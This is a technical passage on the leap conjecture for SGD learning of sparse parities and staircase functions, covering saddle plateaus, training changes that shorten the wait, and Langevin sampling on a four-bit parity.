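Neither a parity of two bits nor a parity of ten has the merged-staircase property, but their leaps differ. In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the leap determines how the waiting time grows with d.

### Counting new bits

The leap is the largest number of new bits in any monomial, under the order that makes this number smallest:

Leap = min over orders of max over i of |Si \ (S1 ∪ … ∪ Si−1)|

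Finding the leap doesn't require trying every order of the monomials. The test for the merged-staircase property also finds it if each step picks the monomial with the fewest unknown bits, however many there are. The leap is the largest number of bits added in a single step. The functions with the merged-staircase property are those of leap 1.

| Function | New bits, in the best order | Leap |
|---|---|---|
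| z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z1z2 + z1z2z3z4 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| z1 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4z5z6 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| z1z2z3z4 | 4 | 4 |
| z1 + z1z2z3 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| z1 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 | 1, 6 | 6 |

The function z1 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 has leap 6 because z1 doesn't occur in the long monomial, so learning z1 first doesn't help with learning that monomial. Adding the term z1z2z3 lowers the leap to 4 because z2 and z3 can then be learned first.

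Biasing the input bits can lower a function's leap, as it does for the two-bit parity. According to *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025), if each bit has its own randomly chosen bias, most functions of a few bits have leap 1, and a two-layer network learns them in time proportional to d.

The definition also extends to inputs that are standard normal numbers instead of bits, with Hermite polynomials replacing the single bits. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. A new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial, so z³ − 3z has leap 3 although it involves only one variable. The function z³ − 2z has leap 1, because it is the sum of z³ − 3z and z. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on both functions with d = 500. The loss got stuck on a plateau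 for z³ − 3z but not for z³ − 2z.

Normal inputs have no preferred axes, since rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, but a rotation can change the leap. For example, z1 + z2 + z1z2 has leap 1. In the rotated variables u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2, the same function is

√2·u1 + ½(u1² − 1) − ½(u2² − 1)

and it has leap 2, because u2 appears only through its square. For normal inputs Abbe and colleagues therefore take the largest leap over all rotations.

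### The conjecture

Suppose a fully connected network with random, rotationally symmetric starting weights trains by online SGD on the squared loss, with one example per step. The conjecture is that it reaches a small error on a function of leap L after about

d^max(L − 1, 1)

steps and not before, leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of relevant bits has to stay fixed as d grows. The total arithmetic has one more factor of d, so it grows like d^max(L, 2).

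The conjecture allows exceptions for special choices of coefficients, such as those of the symmetric leap-1 functions that the merged-staircase theorem also excludes. Abbe and colleagues expect the symmetry to add only logarithmic factors.

For the four-bit staircase and the four-bit parity, which have leaps of 1 and 4, this gives waits of about d and d³ steps. Adding z1z2 to the parity lowers the leap to 2, and the predicted wait drops from d³ to d, up to logarithmic factors. In the simplified calculation below, the wait for 100 bits is more than 200 times shorter, although the network has an extra monomial to learn. The extra monomial doesn't help linear methods, because the longest monomial still has four bits.

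### Where the exponent comes from

Abbe and colleagues explain the exponent with a simplified calculation that follows a single hidden unit. The output weights start so small that the network's output is close to zero, and each unit responds to the labels without interference from the others. Suppose that the target is a parity of k bits and that all the unit's weights start at 1/√d. On average, the gradient then pulls each relevant weight w at a rate proportional to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights:

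w′ = w^(k−1)

This is the equation of the disjoint-PolyNet. Let T be the step size η times the number of steps t. For k ≥ 3, starting from 1/√d, w reaches about 1 when T is roughly d^((k−2)/2)/(k − 2).

Larger steps would reach this T sooner, but noise limits the step size. The gradient from one example has a random part of roughly constant size in every weight, whereas the average pull at the start is only d^(−(k−1)/2), or 0.001 for k = 4 and d = 100. Over t steps the random parts add up to about η√t. This sum has to stay below the starting weights of 1/√d, because the direction of the pull depends on the signs of those weights. Combining η√t = 1/√d with ηt = T gives

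t = d · T²

For large d, t therefore grows like d^(k−1), and the step size shrinks like d^(−k/2). With all the constants set to 1 and d = 100, the waiting times are:

| New bits k | Growth of w | T for w to go from 0.1 to 1 | Steps, d · T² | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w′ = 1 | 0.9 | 81 | d |
| 2 | w′ = w | 2.3 | 530 | d (log d)² |
| 3 | w′ = w² | 9 | 8,100 | d² |
| 4 | w′ = w³ | 49.5 | 245,000 | d³ |
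| 5 | w′ = w⁴ | 333 | 11 million | d⁴ |

For a single new bit, T doesn't grow with d, but averaging out the noise still takes about d steps, so the exponent never falls below 1. The irrelevant weights hardly move, because the gradient on each is proportional to the weight's own small size times w^k, which changes it by at most a constant factor over the whole run.

The same calculation shows why only new bits matter. Suppose the target is z1 + z1z2z3z4 and the network has already learned z1. The pull on the weight for z2 is the product of the weights for z1, z3 and z4. The weight for z1 is no longer small, so the pull is about 1/d, as it is for a three-bit parity, instead of 1/d^(3/2).

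The 2022 simulations in which SGD escaped after about 10,000 and 250,000 examples also used d = 100, so they provide a rough check on the table. After learning z1, the network had to find two new bits together in the first case and three in the second. The table gives 530 and 8,100 steps for these. The simulated waits are 20 to 30 times longer, which isn't surprising because the calculation sets every constant to 1. The second wait is 25 times as long as the first in the simulations and 15 times as long in the table, so the calculation gets the relative length of the waits roughly right at this one value of d.

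### Plateaus as saddles

In their main simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers of a network with 300 hidden units at a constant step size. The target, on d = 100 bits, was a sum of four nested monomials:

z1 + z1z2…z5 + z1z2…z9 + z1z2…z14

The four monomials add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The error fell in four sudden drops with plateaus between them. According to the paper, the network learned z1 in roughly d steps, each of the next two monomials in about d³, and the last in about d⁴, which matches the conjectured exponents. The last monomial is a parity of 14 bits. By the conjecture, it would take about d^13 steps, or 10^26, to learn on its own, but it took about 10^8 as the final part of this sum.

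At each plateau, training stays near a saddle point. The network has fitted every monomial it can reach, and the gradient for each remaining relevant weight is a product of several small weights, so the loss is almost flat. Once the weights on one group of new bits have grown large, the error drops, and the next group starts from small weights. All four monomials have weight 1, so by the sum-of-squares rule the plateaus should lie at mean squared errors of 3, 2 and 1.

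These exponents come from a single value of d, but Abbe and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on z1 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4z5z6 with d = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as d grew, until the networks stayed near saddles for most of the run. Stages also appeared with normally distributed inputs and a non-polynomial target, the sum of a product of two tanh functions and a product of five. The network fitted the first product, which has two new variables, after a short plateau, and the second, which adds three, after a longer one.

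The leap predicts how long a network takes to find the relevant inputs, but finding them doesn't always complete the task. With normally distributed inputs and the target z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, a two-layer network quickly found the three variables but then struggled to fit the products, while a five-layer network fitted them faster. Abbe and colleagues leave the reason open.

### What the theorem covers

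The proof is for normally distributed inputs. For binary inputs, the merged-staircase theorem covers leap 1, but the waiting time for larger leaps is a conjecture. The closest proof is by Kou and colleagues, who show that a modified version of SGD can learn a single parity of k bits from about d^(k−1) examples.

Abbe and colleagues also change the training procedure to prove their theorem. They train the first layer with the output weights fixed at tiny values, and then train the output weights alone. Since the output weights can't adjust during the first phase, the error doesn't shrink, and the weights on the relevant variables would keep growing after the network has found those variables. The procedure therefore clips large weights at a fixed size and rescales the small ones after every step. The theorem assumes that the relevant variables are among the original inputs, and that the target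 is a sum of nested products, each of which raises the degree by at least 2.

Under these conditions, a function of leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps. In each hidden unit whose starting signs suit every product in the sum, the weights on all the relevant variables reach the clipping size, while the weights on the other variables stay close to their starting values. For a sum of m products of distinct variables, about one unit in 2^m has suitable signs. The final stage, fitting the output weights, has been proved to work only for such sums and for a single Hermite polynomial of one variable.

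For a single product of D variables, the theorem also shows that a small network needs this long training time, up to a factor that is a power of log d. If first-layer training stops sooner by such a factor, no choice of output weights reduces the error below about 1 − (log d)/d^D, where 1 is the error of always answering 0.

The theorem is less precise about the earlier stages, because the largest leap sets the step size, which is needlessly small for the other stages. For a function with leaps of 2 and then 4, the first stage takes about d² steps in the proof with a constant step size, although the conjectured time for a leap of 2 is about d. Abbe and colleagues recover the shorter time by starting with larger steps and reducing them at each stage, which works if the leaps increase along the way. In their simulations, a constant step size also gave the shorter times. They suspect that training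 both layers together keeps the noise under control, but they can't yet analyse that case. If a small leap follows a large one, different units may reach the later stage at different times, and they expect a clear plateau only at the largest leap.

A lower bound for learners that work from averages supports the conjectured exponent in the Boolean case. Suppose the learner is given all the bits it can reach with leaps smaller than L. Every monomial it still has to find contains at least L unknown bits. There are about d^L ways to place L bits, so by the argument from Parseval's theorem, a query's squared correlation with the missing part averages about 1/d^L. A learner making correlational queries with a fixed tolerance therefore needs on the order of d^L of them. For leaps of 2 or more, this matches the total arithmetic in the conjecture, d^(L−1) steps with d derivatives each. For normal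 inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove only d^(L/2), though they expect d^L there too. The bound assumes that each average comes with an error, but online SGD sees single examples, so the bound doesn't rule out that SGD does better.

### Stages in other networks

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove a staged picture without layer-by-layer training or clipping. Their target is the sum of two ReLU units,

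max(0, v1·x) + max(0, v2·x)

where v1 and v2 are unit-length arrows at an angle of at most 90 degrees and the inputs are normal. The function's leap is 2. Swapping the two arrows leaves the function unchanged but reverses the sign of the input's component along v1 − v2, so the function has no term linear in that component. Along the direction halfway between the arrows there is a linear term, which gives a leap of 1.

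The student network has the same form, with two arrows that start near zero. Li and colleagues study its training under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps and unlimited data. Both arrows first turn to the halfway direction and approach a saddle where they coincide. They then separate and, for typical starting weights, end at v1 and v2. For perpendicular target arrows, we can calculate from their formulas that the mean squared error is about 1.32 at the start and 0.18 at this saddle, so the plateau begins after the network has removed 87% of the error. For a particular kind of starting point, they prove that the time to leave the saddle grows only like log d, as T does for two new bits. But gradient flow has no noise, so this result doesn't determine how many examples training needs.

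Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, prove that training can jump from saddle to saddle until it reaches a perfect fit. They study two-layer ReLU networks on a fixed set of orthogonal training inputs. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, training approaches a sequence of sudden jumps, with one new hidden unit switching on at each. A short algorithm computes the saddles and the jump times without training the network. In an experiment with six hidden units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the computed times. The waits between jumps depend on the scale of the starting weights and the labels rather than on the leap, because the data have no hidden subset of input coordinates to find.

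A deep network can also plateau for a long time on a function of leap 1 if several of its layers start with small weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a deep network with smooth activation functions stays near its first saddle when its first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others start at normal size. The time is constant for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2 and grows like ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. This is the same pattern as T in the table of waiting times, with r in place of the number of new bits. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 gives about 100 units of time for three small layers and 10,000 for four. The theory requires the label to have some linear correlation with the inputs, so it doesn't apply to parities of two or more bits.

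Rawal and DeWeese also show that when a single-output network learns a target that combines several features, the features all emerge together from the first saddle, in fixed proportions, so there can be fewer stages than features. The leap picture suggests the same for a function such as z1 + z2 + z3, because gradient descent can learn all three bits from the start.

Training can also have more stages than the target has leaps. Zhang and colleagues analyse linear networks with several outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs and so has leap 1, but a network trained from small weights learns the map one direction at a time, starting with the direction in which inputs and outputs correlate most strongly. If the two strongest correlations are 2 and 1 and the weights start at about 0.0001, the weights for the second direction have reached only about 0.01 when those for the first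 reach 1. In networks whose units square their inputs, the stages come from chance differences between the units' starting weights.

Their general explanation is that every solution of a narrow network is also a point of zero slope in a wider one, for example when two hidden units are copies of each other. Training moves from a solution that uses few effective units to one that uses more. This ranks functions by the number of units they need, which is different from ranking them by leap. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, one hidden unit with a sine activation could represent a whole parity, the simplest case by number of units, but SGD still had to search for the bits.

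Proofs for deep nonlinear networks mostly cover a single saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the fastest route away from the first saddle, the weights in deeper layers concentrate in a single direction. The strongest direction in layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. For later saddles, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* proves that if training starts close enough to a saddle where some units have zero weights, it stays there for a long time, while the small weights settle on a direction before they grow. In experiments, training then moves on to another saddle of the same kind, but the paper does not prove this.

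### Why the order depends on history

The cost of a monomial depends on which of its bits the network already knows. For z1z2z3z4 on 100 bits, the simplified calculation gives:

| Bits already known | New bits | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 245,000 |
| z1 | 3 | 8,100 |
| z1 and z2 | 2 | 530 |
| z1, z2 and z3 | 1 | 81 |

Every row has the same monomial, and identifying its four bits from scratch takes the same amount of information. The rows differ only in the starting weights on the known bits. The *information exponent*, an earlier measure for functions of a single direction in the input, describes only the difficulty at the start of training. Abbe and colleagues point out that the leap applies to all of training, because the count of new bits restarts at each saddle.

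Learning one monomial first can even reverse the order in which a network learns two others. Take the target z1z2z3z4 + z5z6z7. By the conjecture, the network learns the three-bit monomial first, after about d² steps, and the four-bit one after about d³. Suppose we add z1z2 to the target and leave the other two monomials and their weights unchanged. The network then learns z1z2 in about d steps, after which z1z2z3z4 has only two new bits and takes about d more. The monomial z5z6z7 still takes about d² steps, so the network now learns it last.

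The loss may not reflect what the network has learned, because that information is in the first-layer weights. In the theorem of Abbe and colleagues, the output weights stay tiny throughout the first phase, so the loss barely changes while the first layer learns one group of variables after another. With the decreasing step sizes, the features available after each stage are enough to fit the monomials found so far, but not the later ones. Abbe and colleagues call this an adaptive form of curriculum learning, in which easy material prepares a learner for harder material. Here nobody sorts the examples by difficulty, since every example is labeled with the complete function.

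Earlier learning can also slow later learning. In the networks that Town and colleagues study, a hidden unit that is still close to zero grows at a rate set by the training examples that activate it, have labels of the right sign and are not yet fitted. If ten such examples all have labels of size 1, the rate is proportional to √10. Once another unit has fitted six of them, the rate becomes proportional to √4, a drop of 37%, and the first unit switches on later than it would have on its own. Their algorithm therefore recomputes every unit's growth rate after each jump.

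## Which changes to training shorten the wait

The leap conjecture assumes a fully connected network, the squared loss, a fresh example at every step and fair-coin inputs. Dropping one of these assumptions can change the wait for the same target function, so the wait depends on the training procedure as well as the target.

### Trading width for examples

Barak and colleagues found that beyond a moderate width, extra hidden units hardly shortened training on sparse parities. Every unit started with weights on all d bits, so they all had roughly the same weak signal. Edelman and colleagues instead gave each unit non-zero starting weights on only s randomly chosen bits. Most units then miss at least one hidden bit, but the few that include them all have a much larger Fourier gap.

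A unit with equal weights on all 101 bits needs about 3.1 million examples to find four hidden ones. If the unit instead has equal weights on only 21 bits, and those include the four hidden ones, the gradient on a hidden bit rises from 0.0004 to 0.0046 and about 23,000 examples are enough. About one in 680 random choices of 21 bits includes all four, so a network of 3,100 units, each with its own random choice, has a 99% chance of containing at least one such unit. The wider network needs fewer examples but more computation, because running 23,000 examples through 3,100 units takes about 70 million unit evaluations, compared with 3.1 million for the single unit with weights on every bit.

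Edelman and colleagues prove that for s smaller than k, a constant number of gradient steps finds the hidden bits with a width of about (d/k)^s and about (d/k)^(k−s−1) examples. A larger s therefore means a wider network and fewer examples, while the product of width and examples stays at about (d/k)^(k−1). Ignoring constants, that product is 15,625 for d = 100 and k = 4, which could mean 25 units and 625 examples or 625 units and 25 examples. In their experiments, wider networks also succeeded with fewer examples, based on 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Networks whose weights barely move need about d^k examples at any width.

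The lower bound also counts luck, meaning the probability of success, as a resource. The product of the number of weights, the number of steps and the number of examples per gradient must be at least about half the number of candidate parities times the probability of success. Accepting a 1% chance of success instead of near certainty therefore lowers the requirement about a hundredfold.

A thousand identical hidden units give a learner the same averages as one, so counting units can be misleading. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, instead measure effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units to a set accuracy. For a k-bit parity, they find that the starting network's effective width times the number of fresh examples must reach about d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors,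 before the gradients depend detectably on the target. For d = 100 and k = 3, that is 10,000 if the constants are 1. A network that only has to represent a known parity needs a number of hidden units proportional to k, regardless of d.

So the large width helps the network find the hidden bits, and the network can discard most of it afterwards. This fits the runs of Merrill and colleagues, in which six or eight of 1,000 hidden units produced the predictions at the end. But Singh and colleagues analyse an idealised learner, whose first layer can't change as long as all the averages it receives are zero, and their matching upper bound uses a specially built network. They also warn that once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, the output weights alone may fit the training set before the first layer has found the hidden bits.

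### What other functions of the label reveal

With the squared loss, the label enters each gradient only as a factor, so online training can detect only the monomials of the label itself. Other functions of the label can contain shorter ones. For example, the target

y = z1z2z3 + z1z2z4

has leap 3, because both monomials have three bits. But z1z2 squares to 1, and so

y² = (z3 + z4)² = 2 + 2z3z4

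A learner that can average y² times a function of the input finds z3 and z4 together. Each monomial is then missing only z1 and z2, so the leap falls from 3 to 2. For d = 100, the learner needs at most 4,950 queries to find the first pair and 4,753 to find the second, compared with up to about 161,700 to find three bits at once. No function of this label can lower the leap further. The label takes only the values −2, 0 and 2, so every function of it is a combination of 1, y and y², and none of these contains a one-bit monomial.

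Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, give a more extreme example, the sum of all four three-bit monomials on four bits. Its leap is also 3. The label is 4, −2, 0, 2 or −4 when zero, one, two, three or four of the bits are −1, so it determines how many bits are −1. We can check on these five values that

(y³ − 10y)/6 = z1 + z2 + z3 + z4

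which has leap 1. Changing the loss gives training access to functions like this. The gradient of the absolute error |y − f| depends only on whether y is above or below the output f. When f is 0, it contains the sign of y, and the average of that sign times z1 is −⅛, although the average of y times z1 is 0. The bits therefore show up one by one from the first step.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For a given loss, they call a set of bits detectable if their product correlates with some function of the label that the gradient of the loss can contain. Counting new bits over the detectable sets gives the exponent of the number of queries needed to find all the relevant bits. For the squared loss, this is the ordinary leap. For the absolute error, every function of the label counts, so no other kind of query about averages gives a better exponent. Other losses can fall between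 these two, and on some targets they do worse than the squared loss.

They tested the rule by training two-layer networks on the four monomials with random weights, at d = 100, 300 and 500. With the squared loss, the number of steps needed to learn grew faster than d. With the absolute error, or with a cubic term added to the squared loss, it grew in proportion to d.

This doesn't help with a single parity, because any function of its two-valued label has the form a + b·y and so introduces no shorter monomial. Joshi and colleagues prove that the leap is the same for correlational and general queries whenever the label takes two values. Label noise that is independent of the inputs doesn't help either, because the average of any function of the noisy label still depends on the inputs only through the parity.

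### Using each example twice

Taking two gradient steps on the same example also lets training with the ordinary squared loss use other functions of the label. The first step adds a multiple of η·y·x to a hidden unit's weights, where η is the step size. When the same x is used again, the squares of its d bits add up to d, so the unit's weighted sum has shifted by about ηd·y times a constant. The activation's slope σ′ at the new sum therefore depends on y, and the second gradient contains y multiplied by a nonlinear function of y. With a fresh example, the shift scales with about √d instead of d and is unrelated to the new label.

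*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for normally distributed inputs. One target is proportional to z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction. The label y has no correlation with z, but its largest positive values come only from large positive z, and its cube does correlate with z (the average of y³z is 324 when y = z³ − 3z). In simulations with d = 5,000, two steps on the same 15,000 examples gave the weights a clear correlation with the hidden direction, while the network learned nothing from training on fresh examples.

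This result disproved a conjecture in the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues that, for a leap L of 2 or more, reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to about d^(L/2). Their main conjecture, which is about fresh examples, still stands. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that large batches aren't necessary. Its procedure takes a provisional step on one example, recomputes the gradient on that example and applies the new gradient to the original weights. For every polynomial of a few hidden directions, about d log² d examples are enough for the weights to start to line up with those directions.

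The product of three normal variables, z1z2z3, is one of these polynomials. Its square, z1²z2²z3², correlates with each of z1², z2² and z3², so each variable can be detected on its own. When the variables are +1 or −1, the squares all equal 1 and this signal disappears. Parities are hard in this setting because their bits and labels take only two values, not because they are products.

For targets that depend on one hidden direction, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent G, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Methods that work from averages need about d^(G/2) examples, or d if G is 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that every polynomial has G = 1 unless it is even, in which case G = 2. An even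 function gives the same label when the hidden direction is reversed, so no function of the label can correlate with z. For z²·exp(−z²), which is not a polynomial, G is 4. They constructed a gradient-based method that needs only about d^(G/2) examples, and in their simulations on this function the number grew like d², as predicted. By their argument, ordinary online SGD needs at least about d³ examples for the same function.

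*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the exponent to targets with several hidden directions, which a learner finds in stages. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) credits Chen and Meka (2020) with transforming the labels by hand to learn polynomials from about d examples. The later work on reuse shows that plain gradient steps make such a transformation on their own. For a parity of k bits, Arnaboldi and colleagues put the exponent at k, and sparse parities are among the functions that reuse doesn't make easy.

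| Target | Leap with the squared loss | A helpful function of the label | Leap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1z2z3 (bits) | 3 | none | 3 |
| z1z2z3 + z1z2z4 (bits) | 3 | y² | 2 |
| sum of the four three-bit monomials on four bits | 3 | (y³ − 10y)/6 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z (normal input) | 3 | y³ | 1 |

### Biased inputs and curricula

Biased inputs lower the leap of a parity to 1, and a short calculation shows how strongly each hidden bit then stands out. Suppose each input bit has mean m, so that it equals +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. For a hidden bit, the average of y·xi is the average of the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits, which is m^(k−1). Subtracting the product of the separate averages, m^k · m, leaves the covariance

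m^(k−1) · (1 − m²)

For m = 0.5 and k = 3 it is 0.19, and for an irrelevant bit it is 0.

In the simplified calculation for a single hidden unit, a weight under a constant pull of 0.19 takes about 2,300 steps to grow from 0.1 to 1 when d = 100, compared with 8,100 for the fair-coin parity of three bits. When d = 1,000, the waits are about 27,000 and 940,000 steps. The target is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the inputs.

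Longer parities need a stronger bias. For ten bits, the covariance is only 0.0015 at m = 0.5, but it rises to 0.074 at the best choice, m = 0.90. At that bias, however, all ten hidden bits are +1 in 61% of the examples, so the network rarely sees most of the other patterns and may fit them badly. A curriculum avoids this by training on biased inputs until the weights on the hidden bits have grown, then switching to fair ones. The parity depends on the same bits after the switch, so the network does not have to find new ones. Edelman and colleagues cite Daniely and Malach (2020) for earlier work on learning parities from hints in the input distribution.

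This kind of curriculum requires control over the inputs. Selecting suitable examples from fair-coin data is impractical, because only about three in ten million 100-bit strings have at least 75 bits equal to +1.

### Starting weights and optimisers

Online SGD takes about d steps to learn even a function of leap 1, although on the order of log d examples are enough to identify it. Joshi and colleagues attribute this gap to symmetry. If a fully connected network's starting weights have no preferred direction, training treats the input axes like any other directions. In effect, it also has to rule out all the rotated versions of the target, which takes at least about d examples. Sparse starting weights, together with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, break the symmetry and can reduce the number of examples to about log d.

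The leap also matters outside neural networks. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a method that alternates between fitting a kernel model, whose features are fixed, and changing the weight of each input coordinate. With slightly more than d^p examples, the method learns the largest part of the target that has leap p or less in a constant number of rounds. If the target is x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 + x3x4x6 and p = 1, that part is x1 + x2 + x1x2x3.

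Changing the optimiser can reverse the order of learning. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix, splits it into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent on linear networks. Gradient descent escapes the saddle for a direction of strength s after a time proportional to 1/s, so it learns the strongest direction first. The simplified Muon avoids the saddles. All directions grow at the same speed and each is complete after a time proportional to √s, so the weakest is complete first. For strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger direction takes a quarter as long as the weaker one under gradient descent but twice as long under the simplified Muon.

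Shortening the wait can make a network generalise worse. In one experiment, a network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats after training on only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, it also got the untrained pairings right, while with the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 just as well but failed on most of the others. In another experiment, on images with a handwritten digit and a single telltale pixel, which optimiser did better depended on the pixel's brightness, so learning in order of strength can help or hurt.

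These experiments do not include sparse parities, and there is reason to expect less benefit on them. Muon computes its update from the same minibatch averages as SGD, so the query bound applies to it too. When the signal from the hidden bits is far below the noise, giving all directions equal strength also amplifies the noise. Skipping a saddle removes the steps spent growing weights whose direction is already clear from the data, but it does not reduce the number of examples needed to find that direction.

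### Labels for the intermediate steps

Giving the learner more labels also shortens the wait. Suppose each example comes with the running products z1, z1z2, z1z2z3 and so on, up to the full parity, so that the labels form a staircase. For ten hidden bits out of 100, a learner can then find the bits one at a time with at most 955 correlational queries. With only the final label, it has to distinguish between about 1.7 × 10^13 candidates.

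A language model that uses chain of thought, writing out its intermediate steps, learns from such labels slightly differently because it reads its own earlier output. Each written step multiplies the previous running product, which is now part of the input, by one new bit. This is a parity of two bits however long the full parity is, so by the leap conjecture learning it takes about d training steps, up to logarithmic factors.

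In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these intermediate steps on transformers that receive examples of a parity in their input and have to apply it to a new string. Each parity had two hidden bits out of ten, which makes 45 tasks, some of which never appeared in training. Without the steps, the transformers did only slightly better than chance on the unseen parities, no matter how many others they had trained on. With the steps, accuracy on the unseen parities became nearly perfect as the number of training tasks grew.

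Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that if each of T steps offers D choices, a learner can solve all D^T tasks after training on about D·ln(100·D·T) randomly chosen ones. For six steps with 20 choices each, that is 188 tasks out of 64 million. The theorem applies to a learner that fits each step by maximum likelihood, not to gradient descent. It also requires the training tasks to be chosen at random, because they show that a learner can fail even after training on nearly all the tasks if an adversary chooses which ones to include.

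Intermediate steps may still be too hard if each one adds several unknown bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a task. For each of 16 input bits, the model writes one bit of its own choice and then a check bit, which is the parity of the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit. Every step is a three-bit parity, and a model that guesses gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 tries on average. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, was trained on 1,024 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, but it never earned more than the small reward for a correctly formatted answer.

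Amani and colleagues revealed nearly all of a correct answer and let the model write only the last step, where a guess succeeds half the time. As the model's rewards improved, they revealed less. It solved the whole task in under 700 training iterations. In their explanation, which they describe as simplified, the model tries both values of its chosen bit, and the correct check bit changes with it. The model learns that dependence first, which leaves a parity of two bits. The experiment shows that a curriculum can work without changing the input distribution.

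### Searching with a language model

A neural network can also help find a parity without gradient descent on the examples. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) showed 100 labeled examples to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it for a Python program that computes the label. They sampled up to five programs, ran them on 100 further examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. On 100-bit inputs, the chosen program was right on every test example, whether the parity was over all the bits, the first half of them, three random bits or ten random bits.

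Transformers with one to two billion weights, trained from scratch or fine-tuned on the same 200 examples, scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on these tasks, where guessing gives 50%. More data did not help in the cases tested. A smaller transformer trained on 100,000 examples fitted its training set perfectly but stayed near chance on the ten-bit parity.

Singhal and colleagues explain the failure of SGD with a lower bound of about √N/2^b examples, where N is the number of candidate parities and b is the number of bits of precision in each gradient value. For the ten-bit parity, √N is about 4.2 million. The bound is about two million examples with b = 1, but with b = 6 it is already below the 100,000 examples on which SGD failed, and at the 32 bits of ordinary arithmetic it is less than one example. The argument from noisy averages, which gives a total of about d^k, explains the failure better.

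Five guesses would practically never hit the right ten bits among 1.7 × 10^13 possibilities, so GPT-5 must have worked out the subset from the examples. Gaussian elimination is one way to do this. With 100 noiseless examples and 100 unknowns, it leaves two solutions on average, and the one with only ten bits is easy to recognise. If GPT-5 used something similar, errors in a few percent of the labels would probably make it fail. The GPT-5 method scored 50.1% on a task whose labels came from the cryptographic function SHA-256, for which no such shortcut is known.

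## What happens when training samples from the posterior

Gradient descent becomes a way of doing Bayesian inference if every step also adds random noise of a suitable size. The weights then never settle, and the share of time they spend in any region approaches the posterior probability of that region. When a network trains this way on a sparse parity, the distribution of its weights therefore converges to the posterior, but this doesn't determine how long convergence takes.

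### Langevin dynamics

The procedure has the name stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step changes a weight w by

−η · (slope of the loss + γw) + √(2η/β) · g

Here η is the step size, γ the strength of the weight decay, and g a fresh random number from a bell curve with variance 1. The constant β, which physicists call the inverse temperature, sets the amount of noise: the larger β is, the less noise there is. For small steps, the long-run distribution of the weights is proportional to

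exp(−β · loss) · exp(−βγ|w|²/2)

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The second factor is a bell-curve prior with variance 1/(βγ). If the loss is the mean squared error and β = n/2, the first factor is the exp(−n·L) of the ordinary posterior, since L is half the mean squared error plus a constant. Weight decay therefore acts as the prior, and the noise level determines how much the data count.

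When the loss has a single valley, training can reach its long-run distribution quickly. For example, with one weight, loss w²/2, no weight decay and β = 100, the long-run distribution is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 0.1. Runs that start at w = 1 with η = 0.01 have an average position of 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500, so by then the starting point has almost no effect. But the result describes only the limit of infinitely many steps, and it doesn't guarantee similar speed when the loss has several valleys or wide flat regions.

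### A sampled network on a four-bit parity

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units in this way on a parity of four bits out of 35. They varied the number of examples from 10 to 10,000 and used seven noise levels, with three runs for each combination. Every step used all the examples. They tracked learning by measuring the weight of the target monomial in the network's output, which is 0 for a network that has learned nothing and 1 for a perfect one.

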